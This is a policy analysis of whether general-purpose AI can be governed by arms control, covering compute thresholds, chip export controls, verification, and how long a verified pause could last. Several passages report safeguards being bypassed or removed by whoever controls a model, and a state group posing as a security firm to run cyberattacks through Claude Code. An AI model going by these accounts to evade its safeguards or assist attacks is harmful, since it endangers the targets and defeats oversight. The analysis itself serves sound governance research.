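| What would civilians lose? | Little, or they have good substitutes | An industry or valuable research | The historical cases |
| Do the governments that matter want an agreement now? | Yes, and they expect it to last | No, or one expects to gain by waiting | NIPP, Vaynman's later book |

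How well an agreement meets the criteria depends on exactly what it restricts. A ban on having anti-satellite weapons meets them poorly, but a ban on blowing up satellites in tests meets them much better, because other countries can track the debris by radar without inspecting anything and no civilian operator needs to blow up satellites. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out such tests with missiles fired from the ground, and 155 states supported a UN resolution that December calling on others to make the same promise.

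When a technology falls into the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules of this kind, which limit what states do with it. They accept that other states can then respond to a violation only after it has happened.

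## 2018 to 2026: general-purpose AI against the criteria

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task, including tasks that nobody specifically trained them for. The best known are the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall in their dead zone, but it was not one of their 29 episodes, so they based the forecast on AI's resemblance to technologies such as drones and cyber weapons. By 2026 there was more evidence, including some on whether AI's military abilities are by-products at all.

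### Where the hacking ability came from

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that the oldest flaw was 27 years old and that independent reviewers had checked only about 198 of the findings by hand.

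Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. That is plausible because repairing software and attacking it share most of their steps. Both involve reading the code, guessing where it might fail, writing an input that makes it fail and studying what happens.

OpenAI, by contrast, said in February 2026 that it had directly trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to identify software vulnerabilities. Companies want that skill to defend themselves, so the hacking ability that comes with it is still a by-product, though a predictable one. Phosgene has a similar history, since dye makers deliberately produced it to make dyes.

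Outsiders cannot check either statement, because developers keep most of their training data secret. A company that has built a dangerous model also has a reason to say it did not intend the danger.

Independent tests are better evidence of how far the ability has advanced. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 runs in May. With so few runs, chance would give the later version a lead this large nearly one time in five even if the two were equally good. The simulated network also had no defenders watching it, so the result applies more to poorly guarded companies than to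 armed forces.

AISI found soon afterwards that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete the attack, so the ability does not depend on one company's methods. On 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber, the highest level in its safety framework. The framework's 2025 edition defines this level roughly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, but it restricted what the company could sell, so it was more than advertising.

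### A weaker case in biology

In a randomised trial with AI models from mid-2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core series of tasks, or about four people and five people respectively. These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped, though the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

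The trial tested novices, but arms control is mainly about states. A government that wants a biological weapon can hire virologists, who already have the manual skill the novices lacked and might use a model to speed up the design. As of October 2026, nobody had published a comparable trial with that year's models.

A model built for office work needs no new ability for military use. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) gives the example of a customer-support language model that an intelligence agency could use to analyse reports. AI's military capabilities in hacking and analysis are therefore clearly by-products of civilian AI development, and those in biology possibly are too.

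### Software made for weapons

Armed forces also use AI that engineers designed specifically for a weapon. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, describes Aegis, an American missile-defence system whose software handles short- and medium-range missiles and would do badly at anything else. Because such software is part of a purpose-built weapon, an agreement can limit it by limiting the weapon. Inspectors can count interceptors without reading the code.

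Hickey adds that narrow software can reassure a rival. On his account, Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy Aegis in 2009 because it would protect against Iran and could do little against Russian missiles. But Russia later complained that launchers for the land-based version could also fire cruise missiles. The two governments could at least argue about a visible launcher, while with a general model they would have nothing similar to examine.

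Even narrow military systems are becoming harder to separate from civilian technology. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe point out that some long-range missiles now use targeting software that draws on the same advances as small commercial drones. For now, though, a cruise missile is still recognizable by its appearance, and the difficult case for arms control is general-purpose models.

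### Telling military from civilian AI

Four of the six attributes concern distinguishability. Hickey rated distinguishability at each stage of an AI system's life: very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power, medium for software and high for military hardware. He describes models as having very limited ability to do harm, which is out of date, but his reasons for most of these ratings do not depend on it.

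An observer can learn almost nothing from a general model's physical characteristics. After training, the model is a long list of numbers in files small enough to carry on a portable drive, and the military copy can be identical to the civilian one. The data centre that trained it is much easier to find, because it draws a lot of power and gives off heat that satellites can detect. But satellite images don't show whose work the computers are doing. Hickey hopes that the chips will help distinguish military from civilian use, since soldiers in the field need durable hardware more than fast hardware. That might work for a drone, but an intelligence agency can use the same chips as a bank.

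Civilian and military models would share most of their development. Developers first train a model on vast amounts of general text, which is the expensive part, and then adjust it with a much smaller set of examples. A military version would diverge at this second stage, called fine-tuning. An army might, for instance, fine-tune a model on satellite images to detect when an enemy moves its missiles. Hickey therefore suggests that an inspector would learn more from the fine-tuning data than from the original training data. He is probably right, but these images are also what the army would least want to show anyone.

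Some military users skip fine-tuning. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about thirty companies and government agencies. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the tool carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign by itself, and about four of the attacks succeeded. The group had posed as a security firm doing legitimate tests.

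The espionage case shows how alike deployment patterns can be, but Anthropic still caught the group because it ran the model on its own systems and could examine the users' requests. A rival government has no such access, and neither does the developer once somebody runs a private copy. Armed forces and security agencies do often keep AI on separate networks, but foreign governments cannot observe that separation. In 2024, for example, Anthropic placed a Claude model in a Top Secret system so that the American nuclear security agency could test it for risks.

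### How fast is conversion?

In September 2026 Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser ones. The safeguards are filters and refusals that stop users from getting help with tasks such as cyberattacks. Whoever controls the model can change them without any retraining, so a government with its own copy could turn a civilian product into a hacking tool as quickly as it could change some settings.

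Such a breakout would be complete before other states had time to notice it, whereas even uranium already enriched to 60% needs days in a centrifuge plant to reach weapons grade.

Users who do not control a model can also sometimes bypass its safeguards. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and the company withdrew them from public release. Dodge and Hochberg report that Amazon researchers had supposedly shown how to bypass the models' safeguards. They also say that the department's letter was vague, and that no leading language model could meet a requirement that its safeguards be impossible to bypass.

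Conversion is much slower when the military use involves a physical object. Hickey counts the costs of further research, testing, and making a model work with existing weapons. A navy that wants a general model to steer missiles would have to do all of this, and a laboratory that wants a pathogen still needs people who can grow it. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that AI could cut some conversions to "hours rather than months", and cite the commercial drones that fighters armed during the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020. Those drones could already fly, and hours is a fair estimate for giving a working drone new software, but not for building a weapon around a model.

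### What inspectors would learn

The other two attributes, range of uses and marginal cost, concern integration. Hickey cites an estimate that applications built on these models could help with around half of the tasks in the economy. He also lists military experiments with target recognition, surveillance, planning, cyber operations and disinformation.

This assessment is firm for civilian use of AI but less certain for military use, because governments say little about how deeply their forces rely on AI, and military experiments may never become routine practice. Vaynman and Volpe were making a forecast when they wrote in 2023 that AI was "poised to become" highly integrated. The uncertainty about military use matters because they think governments worry most about exposing military secrets.

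A single data centre might serve hospitals, banks and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector who could read everything that passed through it would learn far more than one who weighs plutonium in a power station. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe reject an AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. They assume inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. That follows if the agreement limits military uses of AI, but inspectors might need to see much less to verify an agreement on the size of training runs.

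Another copy of a trained model costs almost nothing beyond the computers and electricity to run it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that anyone could download, and Dodge and Hochberg recount that firms including Microsoft and Huawei were offering it within days or weeks. Governments cannot use export licences to recall a model published this way. Dodge and Hochberg also give R1's reported training cost as under $6 million, but that widely repeated figure covered only a final training run and left out the earlier research and the purchase of chips.

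The first copy of a leading AI model is expensive and the next is nearly free, whereas the tenth battleship of a class costs almost as much as the first. Making a model and spreading it therefore need separate assessments. A trained model is about as cheap to spread as any technology in the historical record, but making one takes money and equipment that few organisations have. Much of the disagreement over controlling AI arises because some people look at how models are made and others at how they spread.

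### Like electricity, or like a weapon?

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine, which he called enabling technologies, meaning that they improve many other things and are not weapons themselves. CNAS (2018), a think-tank report he co-wrote, adds that AI is more like these technologies than like a nuclear device or a battleship.

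Naval arms control supports the comparison. Hickey notes that electricity made warships faster and improved their communications. The negotiators of 1922 limited the ships rather than electricity. On this view, governments should assess how AI changes each weapon and negotiate limits on the weapon. A limit on AI itself would also restrict civilian uses, just as a limit on engines would restrict every lorry and tractor as well as tanks.

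Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, such as IBM's quiz-playing Watson and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. General models fit his comparison better in one respect, because they have many more uses. But the AISI tests show that a general model, unlike electricity, can break into a company's network with little help. The technology can now carry out one kind of attack itself, as well as improve other weapons.

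This also complicates Vaynman and Volpe's forecast. A general model belongs with cyber weapons in the dead zone if it is an attack tool, but if it is more like electricity, it is one of the enabling technologies that their study leaves out. They say that states gain little from restraint over most of these, so AI might remain without limits because no state wants them, rather than because of problems with inspection.

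Their case for calling the challenges "insurmountable" is strongest if we assume that governments do want a limit. Any sign that a system is military would be in its code, so inspectors would have to see how the system works. Because so many weapons and products use the same methods, the inspection would also expose things the agreement does not cover. Better knowledge of AI would not remove this conflict, since two sides that understood the technology perfectly could still be unable to show each other how they use it. Evidence since 2023 strongly supports the first step of this argument, but the second depends on how deeply armed forces adopt AI and on what exactly an agreement restricts.

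Dodge and Hochberg go further and call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. They write that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning, a phishing campaign at noon and a protein design in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They think states are really competing over inputs such as computing power, engineers and electricity, and they want the United States to deny these to its rivals rather than negotiate with them. They disclose in a footnote that an AI model, Claude 4.7, wrote most of the section containing this argument, and that the ideas came from a conversation between one of them and the model. Readers can still judge the argument on its merits, but they have a reason to check the facts elsewhere.

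Counting AI models would not work, since a ceiling of 500 per country would mean nothing when anyone can copy a file. But arms control has often worked without counting weapons. The general purpose criterion forbids hostile purposes without setting a numerical limit, and nuclear inspectors mostly count uranium and plutonium in civilian plants. Dodge and Hochberg's proposed chip embargo suggests that a similar approach may be possible for AI. They say that ceilings and inspections cannot work on AI's inputs, yet they expect governments to track chips well enough to keep them from China. They admit that enforcement is leaky, and mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted chips. Such leaks would weaken an embargo as well as a treaty.

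Their more durable objection is political. They believe China would sign an agreement in order to slow the United States down, and would then cheat. The technology's attributes cannot settle whether they are right, although better verification would reduce what China could gain by cheating.

### A limit on superintelligence alone

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, uses Vaynman and Volpe's two dimensions and also concludes that arms control for AI in general is "unlikely to succeed". But it makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which nobody has yet built.

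They argue that a project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres and chips recognisable as AI chips, so satellites could find it and distinguish it from most civilian work. Because no economy yet depends on superintelligence, governments could give it up without closing anything. The disclosure problem would also be manageable if states kept the training computers separate from those that run military AI. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, this would move the target out of the dead zone and into the most favourable group.

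Katzke and Futerman also think verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect. They assume a race would be disastrous even for the winner, because a rival might attack before the project was finished, the developers might lose control of the system, or a few people might use it to take power. If so, each state would prefer mutual restraint to winning, and would race only if it expected the other to.

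Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, winning the race is worth 4, racing against a rival that also races is worth 2, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. If p is the chance that the rival is holding back, the state should hold back when

p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0 ≥ p × 4 + (1 − p) × 2

This is true whenever p is at least 25%, so even unreliable verification would be enough. If winning is worth 9, the state needs to be 67% sure. If winning is worth 12, the condition never holds, because racing is better whatever the rival does.

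The argument therefore depends heavily on how much governments value victory. Dodge and Hochberg, who want the United States to go "as quickly as possible", evidently value victory well above restraint. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that political will is a bigger obstacle than technology, but they expect leaders to come to understand the danger. That expectation is the least certain step in their argument.

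Critics also object that useful AI may lead to superintelligence by small steps. Each model does more jobs than the last, and some of those jobs help to build the next model. A project aimed at superintelligence would produce valuable systems along the way, and companies and armies would adopt them. The dangerous project might therefore never be separate from the economy.

The industry's record so far supports the critics. The companies that talk about building superintelligence sell each of their strongest models, or a restricted version of it, and use the income to pay for the next. Katzke and Futerman's own recommendation also partly supports the critics, because it would apply the treaty to projects developing the most advanced general-purpose systems, a definition that covers the leading commercial developers. An observer could still identify these projects by their size, but not by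 their purpose, and stopping them would deprive civilians of the next generation of ordinary AI products.

A secret government project that released nothing would fit their description better, but nobody has shown that it could keep up with companies that learn from millions of customers.

### What would change the classification

Based on the evidence as of 2026, general-purpose AI models have low distinguishability and high civilian integration, which puts them in or near the dead zone. Some of the underlying ratings are better supported than others.

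| Attribute | Settled | Disputed or unknown | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Military and civilian copies can be identical | Whether a data centre's design can reveal its purpose | Separate chips or sites for military work |
| Development pathways | Both versions share the costly first stage of training | How often armed forces need to fine-tune | Military models that developers train separately from the start |
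| Deployment patterns | A state can use an ordinary commercial product for espionage | Whether armed forces will keep AI on networks that outsiders can recognise | Rules that make the separation visible |
| Conversion speed | Almost immediate for hacking | How much current models help experts in biology | Laboratory trials with newer models, or safeguards that owners cannot remove |
| Range of uses | Very wide in civilian life | How deeply armed forces rely on general models | A shift from general models to specialised ones |
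| Marginal cost | Copies cost almost nothing | How long the first copy will stay expensive | Cheaper training, or much higher running costs |

Governments could bring about several of these changes themselves. In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military systems recognisable. Its members might put a cryptographic mark in every military model, run such models on separate hardware, or require them to keep a human-readable record of their reasoning. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from markets. Their precedent is the separation of missiles from space rockets in the late 1960s, although the superpowers did not intend it to help arms control.

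Under this proposal, a mark would identify only the military systems that their owners declare, so a government could cheat by using an unmarked civilian model, which would work just as well for hacking. Vaynman and Volpe reply that common standards make deception harder, as the NPT did when Iran tried to hide its nuclear work. They also concede that the cartel could work only if a secret lead were short-lived and cheating brought a limited advantage. Those conditions are more plausible for AI inside missiles and drones, where the weapon is still visible, than for a model that can attack a network by itself.

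Technical change could also weaken the case that AI is controllable. Katzke and Futerman note that their plan depends on training runs being very large and housed in very large buildings. If developers learn to spread training across many small sites, or to reach the same ability with much less computing power, a superintelligence project would look like ordinary civilian work, and satellites alone would no longer be enough to find it.

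## 2022 to 2026: limiting AI through chips and training runs

Most plans for limiting advanced AI control the chips used to train models rather than the models themselves. A trained model is a file that anyone can copy, and its military and civilian uses look alike. Chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. The planners of 1946 reasoned the same way when they tried to control uranium instead of knowledge about bombs.

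The usual unit of measurement is the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. It can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and a large training run uses perhaps 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, spread over 90 days, therefore needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ a second × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips

At about $30,000 each, these chips cost nearly a billion dollars. They draw around 32 megawatts, as much as a small town.

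### A short supply chain

Very few companies can make such chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the main bottlenecks. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and does most of the work of joining them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, and that governments could stop production altogether as a last resort.

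Finding the chips already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to particular companies and attributed 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million have other owners, some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips are unaccounted for. A single owner of all these missing chips could carry out about thirty runs of the size above at once, but the chips are probably scattered.

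### American export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling advanced AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China. It presumed that it would refuse most applications. The rule covered a chip only if it was above limits on both the speed of its links to other chips and its processing performance:

processing performance = trillions of operations a second × bits in each number

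Nvidia's A100 scored 312 × 16, or 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had slower links to other chips. In October 2023 the department dropped the condition about links, so Nvidia designed the H20, which scored 148 × 16, or 2,368. The H20 was slow at training, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running trained models. German aircraft designers had likewise designed planes just within the Allied limits in the 1920s.

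Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chip-making equipment in 2023, and the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls in December 2024. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most of the world and required licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

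The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that summer and then asked for 15% of the revenue. In December the president said China could buy the H200, a much better chip, if the government received 25%. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department considers licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000, provided China receives no more than half as many as American customers do. The H200 scores about 15,800. Nvidia's next generation scores about 36,000, so the older presumption of refusal still applies to it. Chinese officials, who want their companies to use domestic chips, discouraged purchases of the H200.

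The policy of 2026 is thus closer to a limit on chip quality than to an embargo. It has also begun to cover models, as in June, when the department's letter to Anthropic treated the company's newest models as controlled exports. China's recorded share of the world's AI chips, about 6%, suggests that the controls have had some effect, although the figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and probably many smuggled ones. DeepSeek still trained a strong model on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to comply with the first rule.

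Export controls limit a rival's AI but leave the exporter free to build what it likes, so they are no substitute for an agreement that binds both sides. They could help such an agreement by giving officials practice in tracking chips. They could also undermine it, because each new restriction gives China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, and a second supply chain would end the concentration of production that makes chips easy to track.

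### How an agreement on training would work

Some governments have already used training compute as a trigger for domestic rules. European Union law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither measure capped the size of training runs.

Several draft agreements would limit the computation used to train AI. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on training. Two put it at 10²⁷ FLOP. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, put it at 10²⁵ and call their scheme a "pause button". The strictest is a 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence.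 The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those above 10²² and move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips into a monitored site.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under that draft, nobody could train an equally capable model in the same way again. Civilians could keep using existing models but would lose any benefits that later ones would have brought.

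*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a milder bargain, in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a threshold before carrying it out. Only an undeclared run would be a violation. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, uses the bargain to study verification and does not claim that either government wants it.

A ban on large training runs and a duty to declare them need much the same verification measures. Factories enter each new chip in a registry, and owners report where it goes. A developer planning a large run declares its size, location and dates. The data centre keeps tamper-evident records of what its chips do, and a joint technical body compares those records with the registry.

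Suppose that a company has 40,000 registered H100s and declares a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips provide 86.4 million chip-hours in that time. The company reports 69.4 million for the declared run, 12 million for serving customers and 3 million idle:

86.4 − 69.4 − 12 − 3 = 2.0 million chip-hours unexplained

The gap is only 2.3% of the total, but that is enough for a training run of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the strictest ceiling. Nuclear accountants have the same difficulty at large plants, where a small percentage of the material can be enough for several bombs.

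Inspectors would therefore need other evidence. Developers save copies of a model during training, so inspectors could rerun a short stretch from one copy and check whether it produces the next. They could also measure a site's power use and the traffic between its chips. If doubt remains, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest switching the chips off and checking that they stay off. Some of these tools exist only as prototypes, and no one has shown that monitoring devices on the chips could resist a government determined to defeat them.

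The response to a forbidden training run has to be quick. If inspectors discover the run after its owner has copied the model, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offence, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access.

### Chips and bomb material compared

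Nuclear safeguards are the obvious precedent for limiting AI. In a 2023 study, Baker found similarities between the two, including the need to count dual-use items and protect related secrets. The differences matter more once someone has trained a dangerous model.

| | Bomb material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | A few specialised plants make it, and plutonium lasts for thousands of years | A few factories make them, but millions are in use and each becomes outdated within years |
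| Visibility | Enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can find on a cloth | Chips leave no such trace, though large sites draw a lot of power |
| Owners | Governments and a small number of licensed companies | Many companies and universities, with far more users who rent |
| Civilian demand | Narrow, and most reactors run on a weaker grade | Very wide, and ordinary customers use the best chips |
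| Copying | Each bomb needs its own material | One training run yields a model that others can copy |

Chips are easier to control than uranium at the point of production because, as Baker notes, their supply chain is more concentrated. They also become less useful with age, so a stock that a government hid today would be weaker in five years. But unlike the plutonium in a bomb, chips are not used up, and those that trained one model can start on another the next day.

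AI differs most from nuclear weapons in how easily a trained model can be copied. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The largest openly published models take up about a terabyte. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs and let inspectors account for the uranium, but a government that deleted a model could not prove it had kept no copy, because nobody has found a way to verify deletion. Controls on large clusters are therefore most useful before a training run ends.

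### How a threshold wears away

A compute threshold is a substitute for what governments really care about, which is what a model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If a capability needs C FLOP today and efficiency improves r times a year, then after t years it needs

C ÷ rᵗ

Barnett cites estimates of r ranging from 3 to 60. The table applies some of them to a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, with the same assumptions about the H100 as before.

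| Efficiency gain a year | FLOP needed after two years | H100s needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 9 |

A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would stop covering this capability after 2.1 years at the slowest of these rates and after 1.3 years at a rate of sixfold a year. Better chips would further reduce the figures in the last column. The highest estimate warrants caution, because gains of that size would soon put dangerous models within reach of hobbyists, but the lower estimates are enough to make a fixed ceiling ineffective.

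Running a model for longer has a similar effect. Recent models "reason" by writing long drafts before they answer, and they often do better if they write more or make several attempts. This extra computation does not add to the training total, so an agreement that counts only training would miss it. If it lets a developer train with a tenth as much computation, the two-year figures fall again, to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP with threefold annual gains and 2.8 × 10²³ with sixfold gains. The model needs the extra computation each time somebody uses it, however, and Barnett points out that very heavy use might still need a large cluster that inspectors already watch.

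Governments can lower the threshold as efficiency improves. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts do so whenever tests show a model reaching a known standard with less compute. This is fairly easy within one country, and the European Commission can already revise the EU's threshold without new legislation. But if rival states have agreed on a threshold, each revision could reopen negotiations between them.

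A lower threshold also covers many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need, and that between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Satellites can find most of the sites above 10 megawatts if their owners don't try to hide them, but the smallest sites look like ordinary commercial premises. After two years of threefold gains, the capability in the table needs a site too small for satellites to find reliably. The evidence on satellites comes from one public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

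### When better monitoring makes spying easier

Daley argues that closer monitoring can make agreement harder, and his first example is the nuclear test ban. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt and how much spying a government was willing to accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

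A log of chip use shows whether a company kept to its declaration. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and records of power use, it may also show how often a laboratory runs experiments, where its equipment fails and how fast the country could mobilise its computers in a crisis. AI makes such inferences easier, and a rival can store the logs and study them later with better tools. The inspected state therefore hands over less, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying.

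In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises the chance of detecting a violation but reduces how much the inspected state can safely reveal. Daley cannot show which effect is larger because no such agreement exists. Still, his warning is a reason to doubt that technology alone will solve the problem.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitoring equipment should separate the compliance result from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. The software that reports only listed chemicals and the scanner that measured only part of a Soviet missile both worked on this principle, but they were designed to detect something known. A chip monitor may have to detect a kind of training that nobody has used before. Daley also admits that filtering against a hostile government remains unproven.

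Daley also wants independent experts to test each alleged loophole, so that opponents cannot stop an agreement by naming one after another. The United States and China could begin joint technical trials before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the test ban, but it took two decades, and he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. None of these measures would help if one government expected a small lead to become permanent, because it would have no reason to warn its rival.

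### How long a pause could last

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Agreements Have a Clock* how long two rivals could keep up a verified pause. He takes the idea from a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause for five years.

His model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up. That is twice its original lag, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. Computing capacity doubles every six months, even during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. It needs 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 if it starts after two.

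Gan then assigns values to the outcomes. For each country mutual restraint is worth 2.5, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If the other side discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. With p as the chance of discovery, a country will comply if

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

so p must be at least 32%. Monitors have to reach that figure before the follower catches up, and the less time they have, the more monitoring they need each month. Neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the cost Gan assumes, the bargain fails once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

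| Condition | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| Gan's basic case | 18.9 |
| Both also do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Equal safety research helps because it makes restraint safer and so more valuable. The example assumes a 36-month pause, so the model's range ends at 31.8 months. After that point, the pause would expire before a secret programme could catch up.

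Gan presents the dates as illustrations, and they depend on values he chose. When he instead uses risks based on the original scenario, a full-speed race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather be overtaken than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter the other country. Even in the basic case, a secret attempt has a 32% chance of being discovered, so about two in three would succeed. The model also leaves out the secrets that monitoring reveals, which Daley considers a major drawback of monitoring.

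The existence of the clock is more robust than the dates. The clock runs because the stock of chips grows while the AI does not improve. An agreement that also capped chip production would slow it, and in the model, completely stopping the growth of research capacity would halt it. Capping chip production would burden civilians more than pausing training would, because hospitals and banks would compete for a fixed supply of computers.

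### Restricting the research

Chip limits do not prevent the efficiency gains that weaken them. The 2025 draft treaty would therefore also ban some research, mainly work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade the monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify compliance with such a ban and lists 28 methods.

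AI research is hard to monitor because good ideas often need little equipment. Scher cites an earlier study which found that researchers had used fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half the methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. There is no known way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and large experiments are easier to notice. Probably only tens of thousands of people can advance the field, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them.

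Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to help most. Rewarding informants has a working precedent at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At declared companies, software could read the code and alert inspectors only when it found a forbidden method. Inspectors could also refuse to allow a new method on large monitored clusters, so a secret group that made a discovery might have nowhere to apply it at full scale.

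He guesses that a criminal ban would cut research on leading models to between 1 and 10% of its present level. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain each year would become one of at most 12%:

3⁰·¹ ≈ 1.12

The capability that fell below a 10²⁵ ceiling in 2.1 years would then take 21 years. Scher calls his guess speculative, and progress may not slow in proportion. But the example shows why the drafters think chip limits alone would fail within a few years.

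Earlier attempts to restrict research give little reason for optimism. The American government could not keep public-key cryptography secret, and its broad rule on dangerous biology has delayed work on tuberculosis. Scher leaves open which research would be illegal. This is the hardest question, because a method that makes training cheaper helps a hospital as much as a weapons laboratory. An American ban on publishing code would also face the same free-speech objections that troubled the encryption rules. Scher warns that governments could use the same surveillance against political opponents, and is unsure how well any of these measures would work.

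AI systems may soon do much of the research. A government would then need chips and a capable model but few human experts, leaving fewer people to interview or recruit as informants.

### Is it feasible?

Baker's 2023 study makes the best case for optimism. He argues that negotiators have overcome each foreseeable obstacle in at least one nuclear agreement. The superpowers told each other where their missile bases were and let inspectors stand close to warheads that were covered to protect secrets. He roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost no more than nuclear safeguards if the rules exempted ordinary computers. Strong inspection systems grew out of weak ones, so governments could start with a registry and add to it. His conclusion depends on chip checks that protect secrets, which engineers have yet to perfect. It also depends on narrow rules, which governments would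 have to widen as AI came to need less computing power.

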